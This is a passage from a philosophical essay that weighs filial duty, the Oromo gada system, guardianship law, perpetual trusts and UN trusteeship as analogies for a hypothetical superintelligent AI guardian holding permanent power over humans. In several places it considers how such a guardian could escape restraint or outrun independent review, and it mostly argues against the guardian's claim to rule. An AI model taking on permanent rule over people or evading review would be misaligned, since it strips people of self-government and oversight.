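Simon Keller compared these accounts in *Four Theories of Filial Duty* (2006) and preferred one based on "special goods", which parents and children can get from each other but from hardly anyone else. A taxi driver can take an old man to the clinic and a pension can pay his rent, but only his own child can give him the pleasure of watching that child's life unfold. Keller argued that because the parent can get such goods from almost no one else, the child has a duty to provide them when able. The child gets special goods from the parent too,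 such as advice from someone who has known them since birth.

Keller's distinction helps explain why Chinese courts struggle with visits. Money is worth the same to a parent whether or not the child gives it willingly, so little is lost when a judge orders the child to pay. But if a daughter visits her father once a month because a court told her to, he may get very little of what he wanted.

The special goods theory supports parents' earlier authority over their children better than the other theories do. It suggests a reason for parents to raise their own child even if a better-qualified stranger is available, since the lifelong relationship might never form if the stranger took over. But this reason depends on the relationship and doesn't require anyone to become frail. A healthy woman of eighty who needs no help from her son can still enjoy his company, and so could the ageless mother.

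### More equal over time

Role reversal might also matter because it changes the relationship between parent and child over their lives. A man whose father washed him when he was two may wash his father fifty years later. Each has then been helpless in front of the other, which makes the child's early dependence look less like inferior rank and more like a stage everyone passes through. An ageless guardian would never go through that stage, and its wards would never see it need them.

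Role reversal does little to make people equal. For most of their shared lives, such as when the parent is sixty and the child is thirty, both are independent and neither has power over the other. They became equals because the child grew up, and would have done so even if the parent never became ill. The parent's frailty can then give the child power over the parent. The father in the Singapore welfare home depended so heavily on his son's goodwill that he gave up a legal claim to protect it, and it would be odd to say that this made up for the years when his son had depended on him. Whether inequality at one age can cancel inequality at another depends on whether fairness applies to whole lives or to each moment, and role reversal alone cannot settle that.

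### The parent who expects to need the child

A parent who expects to need a child later has a selfish reason to treat the child well now. Most parents have better reasons, such as love, so this one matters mainly when those fail.

Suppose a mother can gain 10 units of whatever she values by taking her son out of school to work in her shop. If she does, he will refuse to look after her when she is old. His care would be worth 40 to her, there is a 0.6 chance that she will need it, and because it is decades away she counts it at half its value. Her expected loss is 0.6 × 40 × 0.5 = 12, which is more than the 10 she would gain, so she leaves him in school.

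If the chance of needing care is only 0.3, the expected loss falls to 6 and she takes him out. She breaks even at a chance of 0.5. The discount is not extreme, since discounting the future by 2 per cent a year halves the value of anything thirty-five years away. A guardian that never needs care has an expected loss of 0, so it has no reason of this kind to hold back, however little it gains from mistreating its wards.

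The calculation assumes that the son can withhold his care and that nobody else can replace it. The table shows what happens if either assumption fails. It treats 15 of the 40 units as money, which a court could order, and the other 25 as company and willing help, which a court could not.

| The mother's situation | Expected loss | Is it more than the gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to need care (0.6) | 0.6 × 40 × 0.5 = 12 | Yes |
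| Less likely to need care (0.3) | 0.3 × 40 × 0.5 = 6 | No |
| Likely to need care, but a court will make her son pay whatever she did | 0.6 × 25 × 0.5 = 7.5 | No |
| The same, but her son has an even chance of proving mistreatment and then pays nothing | 0.6 × 32.5 × 0.5 = 9.75 | No |
| Likely to need care, but can hire someone just as good for 15 | 0.6 × 15 × 0.5 = 4.5 | No |
| Never needs care | 0 | No |

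A law that guarantees support can therefore weaken the restraint, because parents know they will get something even if they behave badly. China's law as written comes closest to the third row and Singapore's to the fourth. The numbers are invented, and a mother deciding whether to take her son out of school is probably not thinking about a tribunal. But the law can still affect the child. REACH describes a woman it calls Betty, who left home at seventeen because her mother and her mother's partner abused her. When her mother claimed maintenance years later, Betty found the process so distressing that she agreed during mediation to pay every month, and the case closed before any hearing could consider the abuse.

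Children whose parents claimed support from them alleged abuse, neglect or abandonment in about a quarter of cases before the Commissioner and a third of those before the Tribunal. When such cases reached a hearing, the Tribunal often found that severe abuse had occurred and dismissed most of the claims. All of these parents came to want their children's support, so if the allegations were true, the prospect of wanting it had not stopped them from mistreating their children. The figures do not measure how often that prospect restrains parents in general, because parents whose children support them willingly have no reason to make a claim.

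Singapore has since tightened the rules. Parents with a record of abusing, neglecting or abandoning a child now need the Tribunal's permission before they can claim from that child, and the Tribunal normally decides without informing the child. The change is meant to spare victims, but it also makes parents who mistreated a child more likely to lose support later, at least when someone recorded the mistreatment at the time.

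The economists Douglas Bernheim, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in *The Strategic Bequest Motive* (1985) that some parents also use the prospect of an inheritance to get attention from their grown children. The threat to disinherit a child is believable only if the money can go to someone else the parent cares about. An only child can ignore the threat, because most parents would rather leave it to that child than to a stranger.

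"The Strategic Bequest Motive" (1985) tested whether parents use the prospect of an inheritance to get more attention from their grown children. It used an American survey that followed about 11,000 people, aged 58 to 63 in 1969, for ten years, and compared how often their children visited or telephoned with how much wealth the parents could leave them. Contact increased with this wealth in families with two or more children, but not in families with one child. Wealth that parents could not pass on, such as pension rights, did not have the same effect, which suggests that the children were not simply fonder of well-off parents.

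Later work has weakened the case. Maria Perozek (1998) used a different American survey that recorded more about each child and family, and the link between wealth and attention did not hold up once she accounted for these details. Mark Wilhelm (1996) found that children received exactly equal shares in about two-thirds of the wealthy American estates he studied, which is hard to reconcile with parents rewarding the most attentive child. A defender could answer that parents never have to carry out a successful threat, but then we would see equal shares whether or not the parents had made one.

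If Bernheim and his colleagues were right about some families, the restraint argument is weaker for those families. A rich father who needs care can make his children compete for the house, so he doesn't have to rely on having been kind. His need restrains him only if he has little to offer besides kindness.

Expecting to need care can also give parents a reason to hold on to their children. A mother afraid of being alone at eighty might discourage her daughter from taking a job abroad, or bring her up to feel guilty about leaving. The prospect of depending on her daughter stops the mother from being cruel, but it might also make her possessive. An ageless guardian would at least not have this motive for keeping its wards close.

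The restraint also cannot be a condition of parental authority, because parents who lack it keep their right to make decisions. A woman with a large pension and private nurses may never need her children. A man with a terminal illness may know he will die before his daughter turns ten. Their expected loss is zero or close to it, as it is for the ageless guardian. Yet nobody thinks either of them has less right than other parents to decide when a three-year-old goes to bed.

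Someone who thinks restraint matters could answer that other people check the dying father's power. His sister visits, a doctor would notice bruises, and a court could take the child away. Without these checks his power would be more worrying, though most people would probably still accept it, because a three-year-old cannot look after herself and somebody has to. That argument is harder to make for a guardian over competent adults. If the guardian also needs nothing from them, all restraint on it would have to come from elsewhere, and a sister or a family court would not be strong enough to restrain it.

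## Taking turns at ruling: the Oromo gada system

A grown child who looks after a frail parent takes over the work of care, but not the parent's old authority. Under the gada system of the Oromo in Ethiopia and Kenya, men can expect to gain something closer to that authority. They belong to classes that each lead for eight years before handing over to the next, and a son's class takes office forty years after his father's did.

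UNESCO added gada to its list of intangible heritage in 2016. According to its description in Madda Walaabuu Press' *Gada system, an indigenous democratic socio-political system of the Oromo* (2016), each of five classes must pass through a series of grades before it can lead. Some Oromo groups gave up the system after the Ethiopian empire absorbed them in the nineteenth century. The Borana, Oromo herders who live on both sides of the Ethiopia-Kenya border, kept it, and much of the research is about them. Asmarom Legesse's *Gada* (1973) is the classic study, though later anthropologists have disputed large parts of it.

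### One man's life in the system

The Borana form a new class every eight years. A man belongs to the fifth class after his father's, so their classes are forty years apart. All his brothers belong to the same class as he does, however far apart they are in age. Each class moves through the grades on fixed dates. *The Logic of a Generation-Set System and Age-Set System* (Tagawa 2017) lists eight grades and the length of each.

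In March 2025 Guyo Boru Guyo, aged 37, became the 72nd Abba Gada ("father of gada"), the leader of the class in office, according to BBC News' *Thousands celebrate a chief who will only rule for eight years* (2025). His father held the same office from 1986 to 1993, as Abdullahi reports in *Hopes for peace, unity and development*. We can estimate the dates for Guyo's whole life in the system by counting backwards and forwards from the 2025 handover, using Tagawa's grade lengths.

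| Grade | Dates for Guyo's class | Guyo's age | What the grade involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabballe | 1980–1988 | Born near the end | Infants, whom people call "she" and who have only nicknames |
| Gamme | 1988–2004 | 0–16 | Boys receive their names from their fathers |
| Kuusa | 2004–2012 | 16–24 | The class formally begins, and the fathers' class appoints its six councillors |
| Raaba | 2012–2020 | 24–32 | Men may marry; in the past they were the warriors |
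| Doori | 2020–2025 | 32–37 | In the past, the first grade in which men could have children |
| Gada | 2025–2033 | 37–45 | The class leads |
| Yuuba | 2033–2060 | 45–72 | Retired leaders advise their successors |
| Gadaamojji | 2060–2068 | 72–80 | Elders with ritual duties, who may not fight or kill |

The known facts about Guyo fit these dates fairly well. The elders chose him because he had impressed them as a teenager, and he was about sixteen when his class formally began. By the time he took office, people already knew who would replace him in 2033.

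Guyo's father has been missing since 1995, when a political party's forces arrested him. His disappearance did not change the date Guyo's class would take over. A Roman son had to wait for his father to die, but a Borana son can take office while his father is still alive, more than thirty years after the father left office.

### How much power changes hands

Anthropologists disagree about whether the class in office really rules. Legesse treated it as the main holder of political authority. Paul Baxter, who also did fieldwork among the Borana, thought the classes had ritual duties but little direct political power.

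In *Gadaa as an Integrative Factor of Political Organisation*, Bassi takes a position between the two. The leaders of the class in office travel around Borana country with their camps, officially to perform rituals. But Legesse found that a crisis came before or interrupted every ritual they performed in 1963 and 1971, and they were responsible for resolving serious conflicts between clans. Bassi agrees that this is political work but thinks it has limits, because clans and local communities have their own assemblies, which deal with many disputes without the gada council.

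None of these leaders can use force to make people obey. Assemblies decide by consensus, and their severest penalty is a curse that cuts a person off from the community. This is a serious threat to herders, who need other people's help to draw water from the deep wells in the dry season. The Abba Gada also shares his work with other councillors. The Borana divide themselves into two halves, and his successor must come from the half he does not belong to, as Bernardi (1985) explains in *Age Class Systems*. So the power that changes hands every eight years is much weaker than a Roman father's legal power, and far weaker than a superintelligent guardian's would be.

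### Sons born too early or too late

Under the forty-year rule, a man's class depends on his father's class, whatever his own age. If he is born in the year his father's class takes office, he will be forty when his own class does. For each year later he is born, he will be a year younger when his class takes office. The table shows how this works for sons of men in the class of Guyo's father, which took office in about 1985.

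| Year of son's birth | His age when his class takes office in 2025 | His age when it hands over in 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 55 | 63 |
| 1985 | 40 | 48 |
| 2005 | 20 | 28 |
| 2020 | 5 | 13 |
| 2035 | Not yet born | Not yet born |

A son born early is therefore old when his turn comes, and one born late may still be a child or may miss it. *The Folk-Literature of the Galla*, an early study whose title uses an outsiders' name for the Oromo, calculated that men could finish their initiation at any age from 15 to 92.

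To prevent early births, the Borana used to require that if a man had a child before his class reached the doori grade, the parents leave the baby in the bush to die or let townspeople adopt it. Bernardi adds that men could not keep daughters until the third year of the gada grade. Some of Tagawa's informants said that a general assembly relaxed the ban on early children in the early 1970s.

No rule prevents late births. A man with several wives may keep having sons for decades after his class retires, and Bassi writes that most Borana are born too late for their grade to suit their age. Legesse argued that the growing number of such men would destroy the system, but Jorgo questions this prediction in *Gadaa Reconsidered*. A family can partly recover its place if a late-born man becomes a father young. If a boy is ten when his class takes office and has a son at 25, that son will be 25 when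 his own class takes office, 40 years after his father's.

Tagawa thinks the anthropologists have invented the problem. In his view, the Borana see the grades as stages in the life of a class, which can last much longer than any of its members. A man of about ninety told Tagawa that babies were still joining the man's class. Those babies keep the class going, and a class has to complete the final grade even if its older members are dead.

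This may well explain why gada has survived, but it does not help the boy who was five when his class took office and so missed his turn to rule. The Borana have a second system, *hariya*, which groups men by their actual age and lets latecomers go through their rites of passage together. It gives them adult standing, but no second chance at the offices they missed.

### People who never get a turn

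Women are the largest group without a turn. They cannot become Abba Gada or sit on the council of elders, and girls do not go through initiation. At the 2025 handover, women built the accommodation for the week and cooked all the food. But a married woman can stop a fight by laying her ceremonial stick between the two sides, and women can speak at community meetings. Bassi found, though, that in local assemblies, where anyone may talk, only the elders' agreement counts towards a decision.

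Some men never get a turn either. Men from certain clans, each with its own hereditary holy man, take part in the rites of passage but cannot serve on the gada council. The six main councillors must come from the few men born while their class was in the first grade, so most late-born men could never have led. If the Borana judge an Abba Gada corrupt, they may bar his descendants from office.

Even men who are born on time usually spend their turn as members of the class in office while someone else leads it, because only one man becomes chief Abba Gada every eight years.

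### Why a turn might make being ruled fair

Aristotle gave the classic argument for an arrangement like this in *Politics* (book VII, chapter 14). He held that justice requires treating similar people alike, so citizens who are roughly equal should take turns governing and being governed. Age is a natural way to arrange the turns. Nobody minds being governed when he is young, Aristotle wrote, "especially if he will enjoy the same privilege when he reaches the required age". He also thought people learn to command well by first learning to obey.

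Aristotle was too optimistic about how the young feel. Foner and Kertzer, in *Transitions over the Life Course*, compared 21 African societies organised by age and found that moving from one stage to the next regularly caused tension, partly because people competed for the best roles. Among the Samburu of Kenya, for example, warriors cannot marry until the elders promote them, and the elders delay this because they want more wives for themselves. Bernardi says the warriors retaliated by trying to seduce the elders' young wives. He suspects that the conflict had worsened since British rule ended much of the warriors' traditional work. Still, young men seem much less willing to wait when the people in power can postpone their turn than when the calendar sets the date, as it does under gada.

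Whether the young accept being ruled is also a separate question from whether it is fair. The American philosopher Norman Daniels addressed fairness in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), which is mainly about dividing health care between young and old. He pointed out that people do not normally change race or sex, but everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. If a health service gives more of some treatment to the young than to the old, and keeps to that policy, each person gets more at one stage of life and less at another, so people are treated equally over their whole lives. Daniels suggested asking how a prudent person who did not know their present age would spread a fair share of resources over a lifetime.

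The same reasoning can apply to power. Suppose every man obeys for forty years, leads for eight and then retires. The men are unequal at any moment, but they have equal power over their lifetimes. The reasoning works only if the arrangement lasts. If the Borana abolished gada in 2032, the men due to take over in 2033 would have obeyed for forty years without getting their turn to lead.

### A turn later and domination now

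In *Equality and Time* (1989), Dennis McKerlie objected to judging equality only over whole lives. He imagined a society with severe inequality whose members regularly change places, so that everyone's life is equally good in the end. He thought something would still be wrong with it, because at any time some people would be much worse off than others. A boarding school where the older boys beat the younger ones is a smaller example. Each boy who stays long enough later gets a turn at beating others, but that does not make it acceptable to beat him when he is ten.

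Juliana Bidadanure took the objection further in *Justice Across Ages* (2021). She accepts much of Daniels's approach but argues that people also need to be able to live together as equals at every stage of life. A twenty-year-old whom others dominate has a complaint even if he will be in charge at forty.

Defenders of taking turns can answer that ruling people does not always mean dominating them. A parent who sets a bedtime does not treat the child as an inferior, and a gada class that has to win agreement in an assembly hardly dominates anyone who can speak there. That seems right, but it weakens the argument for taking turns. If gada treats young men acceptably, this may be because their leaders cannot force them to do anything, in which case taking turns adds less than Aristotle supposed.

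Early death is another difficulty. If one of Guyo's classmates died at thirty, he spent his whole life under other men's leadership and never shared in it. Daniels could reply that the dead man started out with the same prospects as everyone else. But having an equal chance of a turn is not the same as getting one, and people who die young have usually already lost more than anyone else.

### Wards who are not in the queue

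None of this would help justify an ageless guardian that never gives up its place. Daniels's argument works for age because people grow older. Wards would stay human, so their position would be more like a Borana woman's than a young Borana man's. Neither ruling their own children nor rotating the job among several AI guardians would give them a turn at the guardian's power.

A defender of the guardian could reply that Aristotle also wrote that if some people surpassed the rest as gods and heroes are supposed to surpass humans, and everyone could see it, it would be better for them to rule permanently. He recommended taking turns because no such rulers existed. A superintelligent guardian might come closer to that description than any king has. But being better at ruling does not by itself give anyone the right to rule, just as the neighbour who doubles a woman's savings has no right to use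 them without asking her. Aristotle also thought that unjust governments fall because rulers can never be numerous enough to defeat everyone who turns against them. A superintelligent guardian might not need numbers to do that, so this safeguard might be missing.

The guardian's subjects never get a turn at ruling, which removes one defence of its power but does not prove that the power is unjust. The girl who will die at eight never gets a turn either, yet her parents do not wrong her by ruling her, because she cannot manage alone. A Borana woman who never gets a turn at leading has good reason to object, because she could lead as well as her brothers. An adult who was running her own life competently when the guardian took over would have a similar objection, even if she could not do the guardian's job, because she did not need anyone to run her life for her.

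## Lifelong dependants and trustees that never die

Some adults will never be able to run their own lives, so someone has to look after them for as long as they live. Some guardians, such as a bank that manages a family's money, have no natural lifespan and can outlast every ward. A superintelligent guardian whose wards never caught up with it would combine these two situations, which lawyers have mostly dealt with separately.

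### Children who outlive their parents

Down syndrome comes from an extra copy of chromosome 21 and is one of the most common causes of intellectual disability. Half of the Americans with the condition who died in 1983 were under 25. By 1997 the median age at death had risen to 49, according to a study of death certificates by Yang, Rasmussen and Friedman (2002). Head, Silverman and colleagues (2012), in *Aging and Down Syndrome*, attribute the increase to better medical care. Life expectancy is now about 60.

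*The Influence of Intellectual Disability on Life Expectancy* (Bittles and colleagues, 2002) reports that median life expectancy among people with intellectual disabilities in Western Australia was about 74 years for those with mild disabilities, 68 for moderate and 59 for severe. The table uses these figures to estimate how long a child would outlive a mother who dies at 83.

| Child's condition | Typical length of life | Years without a mother who was 30 at the birth | Years without a mother who was 40 at the birth |
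|---|---|---|---|
| Mild intellectual disability | 74 | 21 | 31 |
| Moderate intellectual disability | 68 | 15 | 25 |
| Severe intellectual disability | 59 | 6 | 16 |
| Down syndrome | 60 | 7 | 17 |

These figures are rough, and many people with severe disabilities still die young. But a parent can no longer count on outliving a severely disabled child.

About 4.9 million Americans have intellectual or developmental disabilities, according to *Innovative Web-Based Future Planning and Well-Being for Caregivers of Individuals*. Nearly three-quarters live with family carers, and a quarter of those carers are over sixty. If each person has one main carer, roughly 900,000 people depend on someone over sixty. Few of these families have a concrete plan for the future, often because they do not know where to start. In *Co‐designing resources to support older people with intellectual disabilities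 and their families*, Anderson‐Kittow, Keagan‐Bull and colleagues (2024) worked with families to produce 102 cards that help them talk about a parent's death and what should happen afterwards.

Those who do plan usually look to another relative, a trust fund or a care home. Siblings often expect to take over, but some in *Navigating a New Normal* doubted they could fit caring around their other responsibilities. Wang and Han (2019), in *Future Planning Among Older Caregivers of Family Members With Intellectual Disability*, surveyed 260 carers in Shanghai, some looking after relatives with mental illness. The carers' first choice was a government-subsidised care facility, even when they imagined an ideal situation.

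An inheritance can put the child at risk. In *Family perceptions of intellectual disability*, a parent in Dar es Salaam expected to leave a son the family house and feared people might kill him for it. *Experiences and support needs of older carers* describes a carer who hoped her son would die before she did.

For these families, the guardian's death is a danger to the ward. A mother in *Navigating a New Normal* knows her son's favourite foods and comforting routines, and thinks nobody else understands him as she does. An ageless guardian would not die and leave the ward without that knowledge. This advantage is strongest for the wards who can do least for themselves.

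However, some of these people already have a guardian that need not die, because an organisation runs their home. In *Living Through the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, families of people in residential care or supported living still worried that standards would fall once they were no longer there to fight for their relatives. They wanted the care to continue after their deaths and someone outside the organisation to keep watching it.

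Lifelong dependence can be mutual. *Mental Ill‐Health in Mothers Caring for Offspring With Intellectual Disabilities* notes that some ageing sons and daughters with intellectual disabilities take on part of their parents' care. A man who will never manage his own bank account can still bring his mother tea, so role reversal can happen without maturity in the legal sense.

### Guardianship under review

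Traditional guardianship law often let a court declare an adult incapable once and hand every decision to a guardian, with no end date. Article 12 of the United Nations' 2006 *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* instead gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, so the law should treat a disabled woman's signature on a lease as hers. States must give people whatever support they need to use this capacity.

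Any measure that affects a person's legal capacity must respect their rights, will and preferences. It must fit their circumstances, avoid conflicts of interest and apply for the shortest time possible. An independent and impartial authority or court must review it regularly.

For someone whose need is permanent, "the shortest time possible" may be a lifetime. The regular review therefore matters more than the time limit, because someone other than the guardian keeps checking whether the need remains. That question is narrower than whether the person is "capable", since a man may need someone to handle his investments but not to choose his friends.

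Many reformers want to go further and replace guardianship with supported decision-making, in which people make their own decisions with the help of chosen supporters who explain the options and help them communicate. Jenny Hatch, an American woman with Down syndrome, became a well-known example in 2013. Her mother and stepfather wanted permanent guardianship, while she wanted to live with two friends who had employed her in their shop. A Virginia judge made the friends her guardians for only one year, during which they were to help her move to supported decision-making.

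Governments disagree about how far Article 12 goes. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the treaty said that states must abolish substitute decision-making, in which a guardian decides for the person. If nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. Canada had already declared that it would keep substitute decision-making in appropriate cases. It also reserved the right not to require regular independent review of every arrangement where another review or appeal was available.

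Canada has a point about the hardest cases. Some people with profound disabilities understand no language, and someone else has to decide whether they have an operation. Calling the decision-maker a supporter may only make that power harder to see. But this argument supports guardianship for fewer people than many courts have placed under it.

Court supervision has also failed clearly capable people. In 2008, a California court put the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship, the state's term for adult guardianship. She recorded albums and performed for years in Las Vegas while her father controlled her money and drew a salary from it. The conservatorship lasted thirteen years and ended only after she publicly asked a judge to end it. She was not a lifelong dependant, and her fame brought her attention that few wards get. A ward who was unknown and could say little would find it much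 harder to show that a court had made a mistake.

Independent review works only if the reviewer can find out the truth and overrule the guardian. But courts often learn about a ward from the guardian, who knows that person best and may have reasons to stay in charge. The problem would be worse with a superintelligent guardian, because it might know far more about its wards than any judge could check.

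### Kittay on dependence

The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay writes about dependence partly from experience, because her daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and needs help with almost everything. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay criticised theories of justice that imagine society as an agreement among independent adults. Everyone begins life dependent, and most people become dependent again through illness or age. A theory that starts from independent adults leaves out dependent people and often their carers, who can't compete for jobs on equal terms while looking after someone.

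Kittay grounds equality in the fact that each of us is "some mother's child", meaning that we survived because someone looked after us. Sesha shares this with a judge, so her dependence does not lower her standing.

Philosophers such as Jeff McMahan, who tie moral standing closely to mental abilities, can object that a relationship gives reasons only to the people in it. A mother's love for her child may explain what she owes the child, but it is less clear why a stranger should owe the child anything. Kittay replies that a stranger can recognise the child as someone's child without sharing the mother's love. This may not persuade someone who thinks abilities are what matter. Still, most of us think it wrong for a nurse to neglect a patient like Sesha, and we don't first ask about the patient's mental abilities.

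Kittay's argument weakens one objection to an ageless guardian. If needing care for life is no disgrace, people who remained wards would not become lesser beings just because their turn to be independent never came. The argument also rules out inferring higher rank from greater ability, as a guardian might want to do.

Kittay also distinguishes unequal power from domination. A carer always has more power than a helpless person, but she calls it domination only when the carer uses that power against the person's interests and for no legitimate purpose. A kind guardian would pass this test even if its guardianship never ended. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) sets a stricter test, under which people are dominated if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Pettit's test supports the independent review in Article 12, because a guardian's kindness does not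 limit its power to interfere.

### The trustee that does not die

In a trust, one person (the settlor) gives property to another (the trustee) to manage for the benefit of others (the beneficiaries). A grandfather might leave shares to a trustee who pays the income to his grandchildren. A friend could serve as trustee but will eventually die, and *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (Dukeminier and Krier, 2003) gives this as one reason to choose a company instead.

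Companies do change, though. Staff leave, banks merge, and one bank may sell all its trusts to another. The grandchildren may end up with a distant institution their grandfather would not have picked. This resembles replacing one AI guardian with another, since the beneficiaries get a new trustee but still don't control the property.

A trustee also has a financial reason to keep a trust going. Trust companies typically charge about 1 per cent a year on the first million dollars. If the trust reinvests everything, a 1 per cent annual fee leaves the beneficiaries after 76 years with about 47 per cent of what they would have had without it. If the trust ended, the beneficiaries could invest the money more cheaply in an index fund, but the trustee would lose its fee.

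### Lives plus twenty-one years

Between about 1680 and 1833, English judges developed a limit on this kind of control, called the rule against perpetuities. Under the rule, an uncertain future right to property is valid only if it must become certain, or fail, within 21 years after the death of someone alive when the settlor created it. Lawyers call that person a "measuring life". The rule limits uncertainty about who will get the property and does not itself make trusts end, but in practice it stops a family trust from continuing generation after generation.

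Suppose a trust's measuring life is a woman aged 30 who dies at 85. The period lasts the remaining 55 years of her life plus 21 more, or 76 years. If the measuring life is a newborn who lives to 100, the period lasts 121 years.

Only human lives can be used to measure the perpetuity period. In *Re Kelly* (1932), which concerned money left for greyhounds, an Irish judge refused to measure it by the lives of dogs or of trees in California. A bank cannot be a measuring life either, so its survival as trustee does not extend the period.

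Dukeminier and Krier explain the period by what a father could know. Landowning fathers worried about leaving estates to incompetent sons. Judges thought a father could reasonably assess the relatives he had met, but he knew nothing about people not yet born. The judges therefore let his decisions bind the living members of his family, and later added time for children in the next generation to grow up.

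The rule could be absurdly strict, because a remote possibility was enough to defeat a gift. A man might leave money to his daughter for life and then to whichever of her children reached 25. The whole gift to the children failed because the daughter might die leaving a three-year-old, who would not turn 25 for another 22 years. It failed even if all her children were adults when the man died.

The rule also allowed a good deal of control. The Michigan lumber baron Wellington Burt, who died in 1919, kept most of his fortune from his heirs until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime. That grandchild died in 1989. In 2011, 92 years after Burt's death, his heirs received an estate worth about $100 million. The rule did eventually release the money, but many of his descendants had died by then.

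### Beneficiaries who want their money now

Beneficiaries who are ready before a trust's end date may be able to end it themselves. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a will directed trustees to hold East India Company stock for a boy and save the income until he was 25. At 21, then the age of majority, he asked for all of it. The court ordered the trustees to hand it over because the property was entirely his and he was old enough to give a valid receipt.

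Under the modern rule, the beneficiaries can end a trust if they are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to everything in it, and agree. Wilde (2023), in *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications*, notes that a settlor cannot simply forbid this. The rule gives the beneficiaries a power of dismissal and uses a standard like Locke's, since a 21-year-old doesn't have to show that he would invest the money better than his trustees.

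Judges have struggled to explain the rule. The usual argument is that if the property belongs to the beneficiary, someone else's old instructions should not keep it from him. Another is that making him wait would be futile, since he could sell his right to the future payment, though at a poor price. The House of Lords admitted in 1895 that the reasons were doubtful, but thought the rule too well settled to question.

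A settlor can avoid the rule indirectly by giving a share to someone who cannot consent, such as an unborn grandchild, but since 1958 English courts have been able to consent on behalf of children and unborn people. The wards in the first half of the problem also need a court's help, because a person who lacks the mental capacity to consent cannot use the power alone.

In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected the English approach. Wilbur Claflin had left his son Adelbert $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment and sued for the remainder before he turned 25. Nobody else had any interest in the money, but the court told him to wait. It held that his father could attach lawful conditions to his own gift, and that Adelbert was less likely to waste the money while his trustees held it.

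Most American courts followed *Claflin*. Beneficiaries could not end a trust early, even by unanimous agreement, if this would defeat an important purpose of the settlor. Removing a bad trustee was also hard, because beneficiaries ordinarily had to prove misconduct or unfitness. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law for American states, has since loosened both rules, but beneficiaries may still need an expensive lawsuit.

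In both cases, the man who made the will wanted an adult heir to wait for his money. The English judges let the heir decide once he came of age, but the American judges followed the will. The American answer was easier to accept while the rule against perpetuities guaranteed that a dead man's control would end.

### States without a time limit

In 1986 Congress introduced a tax on wealth that skips a generation, but exempted the first $1 million from each giver. That money could stay in a trust, free of the tax, for as long as state law let the trust last, so rich families began to want very long trusts. Only Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin had abolished the rule against perpetuities by then. Dukeminier and Krier counted at least seventeen more states that had allowed perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts by 2003. The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and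 Wealth Tax-Free—Forever* later put the total at 28.

Some states kept a limit so distant that it hardly matters. Wyoming chose 1,000 years and Florida 360. A Florida law professor told Dukeminier that he had heard legislators multiplied an earlier limit of ninety years by four. He doubted the story, but was certain that the number was arbitrary. The traditional period at least had a reason, since it was tied to the lives of people the settlor could have known.

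Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, estimated that about $100 billion had moved to states that dropped the rule against perpetuities. States that taxed the income of trusts from elsewhere gained no extra business. In *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (2006), they found that abolishing the rule had not attracted trust business before the 1986 generation-skipping transfer tax. So there is little evidence that families had a strong desire to control distant descendants. States gave up a safeguard about three centuries old largely because banks and lawyers wanted the business.

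Horowitz and Sitkoff (2014), in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, found that nine state constitutions banned perpetuities, but that five of those states had still passed laws meant to allow perpetual trusts. They argued that courts in all nine should refuse to recognise such trusts.

*Claflin* becomes much harsher without a time limit, because restrictions that used to expire can now bind every future generation. The table compares four combinations of the two safeguards.

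| Legal system | Does control have to end? | Can the living end a trust early? |
|---|---|---|
| England today | Usually within 125 years | Yes, if all are competent adults and agree; a court can consent for children and the unborn |
| Massachusetts after *Claflin* | Within lives plus 21 years | Not if this defeats an important purpose of the settlor |
| Manitoba since 1983 | No | Yes, if a court finds that this would benefit the beneficiaries |
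| An American state with perpetual trusts and the *Claflin* rule | No | Not if this defeats an important purpose of the settlor |

Defenders of perpetual trusts can say that many beneficiaries are glad to have one. A trust can protect a reckless heir from creditors and pay for a disabled child's care after the parents die. Such care matters to the families described earlier, some of whom would want a trustee that never dies. Beneficiaries can also work and earn their own money, since a trustee controls only the trust's property.

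Dukeminier and Krier thought that skilled lawyers could solve most of the problems, for example by drafting trusts that let beneficiaries dismiss the trustee. For badly drafted trusts they proposed, among other things, a law letting successive beneficiaries change or end a trust once the beneficiaries whom the settlor knew had died. This would keep the settlor's judgement in force for as long as it could be informed.

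The two remedies differ in who decides whether beneficiaries can dismiss their trustee. If the power depends on the trust document, a man who died in 1990 decides for his descendants in 2190, whereas a general law gives them the power whatever he wanted. Either way, they need a court that can make the trustee obey, and people under a superintelligent guardian might not have one.

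## United Nations trusteeship: guardians that had to leave

States, like banks, can outlast everyone in their care. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations (UN) set up a system in which states would act as temporary guardians of whole peoples.

### Eleven territories

The aim of trusteeship under Article 76 of the UN Charter was the inhabitants' "progressive development towards self-government or independence". How this happened would depend on each territory's circumstances and its people's wishes, and the article sets no deadline.

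Eleven territories came under the system, according to the United Nations' *International Trusteeship System*. Ten had been German colonies before the First World War, and the other was Italian Somaliland. The Charter also let states voluntarily place their other colonies under trusteeship, but none did.

| Territory | Guardian | End of trusteeship |
|---|---|---|
| British Togoland | United Kingdom | 1957, joined Ghana |
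| French Cameroons | France | January 1960 |
| French Togoland | France | April 1960 |
| Somaliland | Italy | July 1960 |
| British Cameroons | United Kingdom | 1961, split between Nigeria and Cameroon |
| Tanganyika | United Kingdom | December 1961 |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | January 1962 |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | July 1962, as Rwanda and Burundi |
| Nauru | Australia, also on behalf of the United Kingdom and New Zealand | 1968 |
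| New Guinea | Australia | 1975, together with Papua |
| Pacific Islands | United States | In stages, ending with Palau in 1994 |

Only Somaliland had a leaving date from the start.

Each guardian sent the UN an annual report based on a questionnaire. Inhabitants could send petitions, and UN missions visited periodically. The Trusteeship Council examined this evidence and made recommendations. But under the United Nations' *Chapter XIII*, the Council had to agree the dates of visits with the guardian and consult it about petitions.

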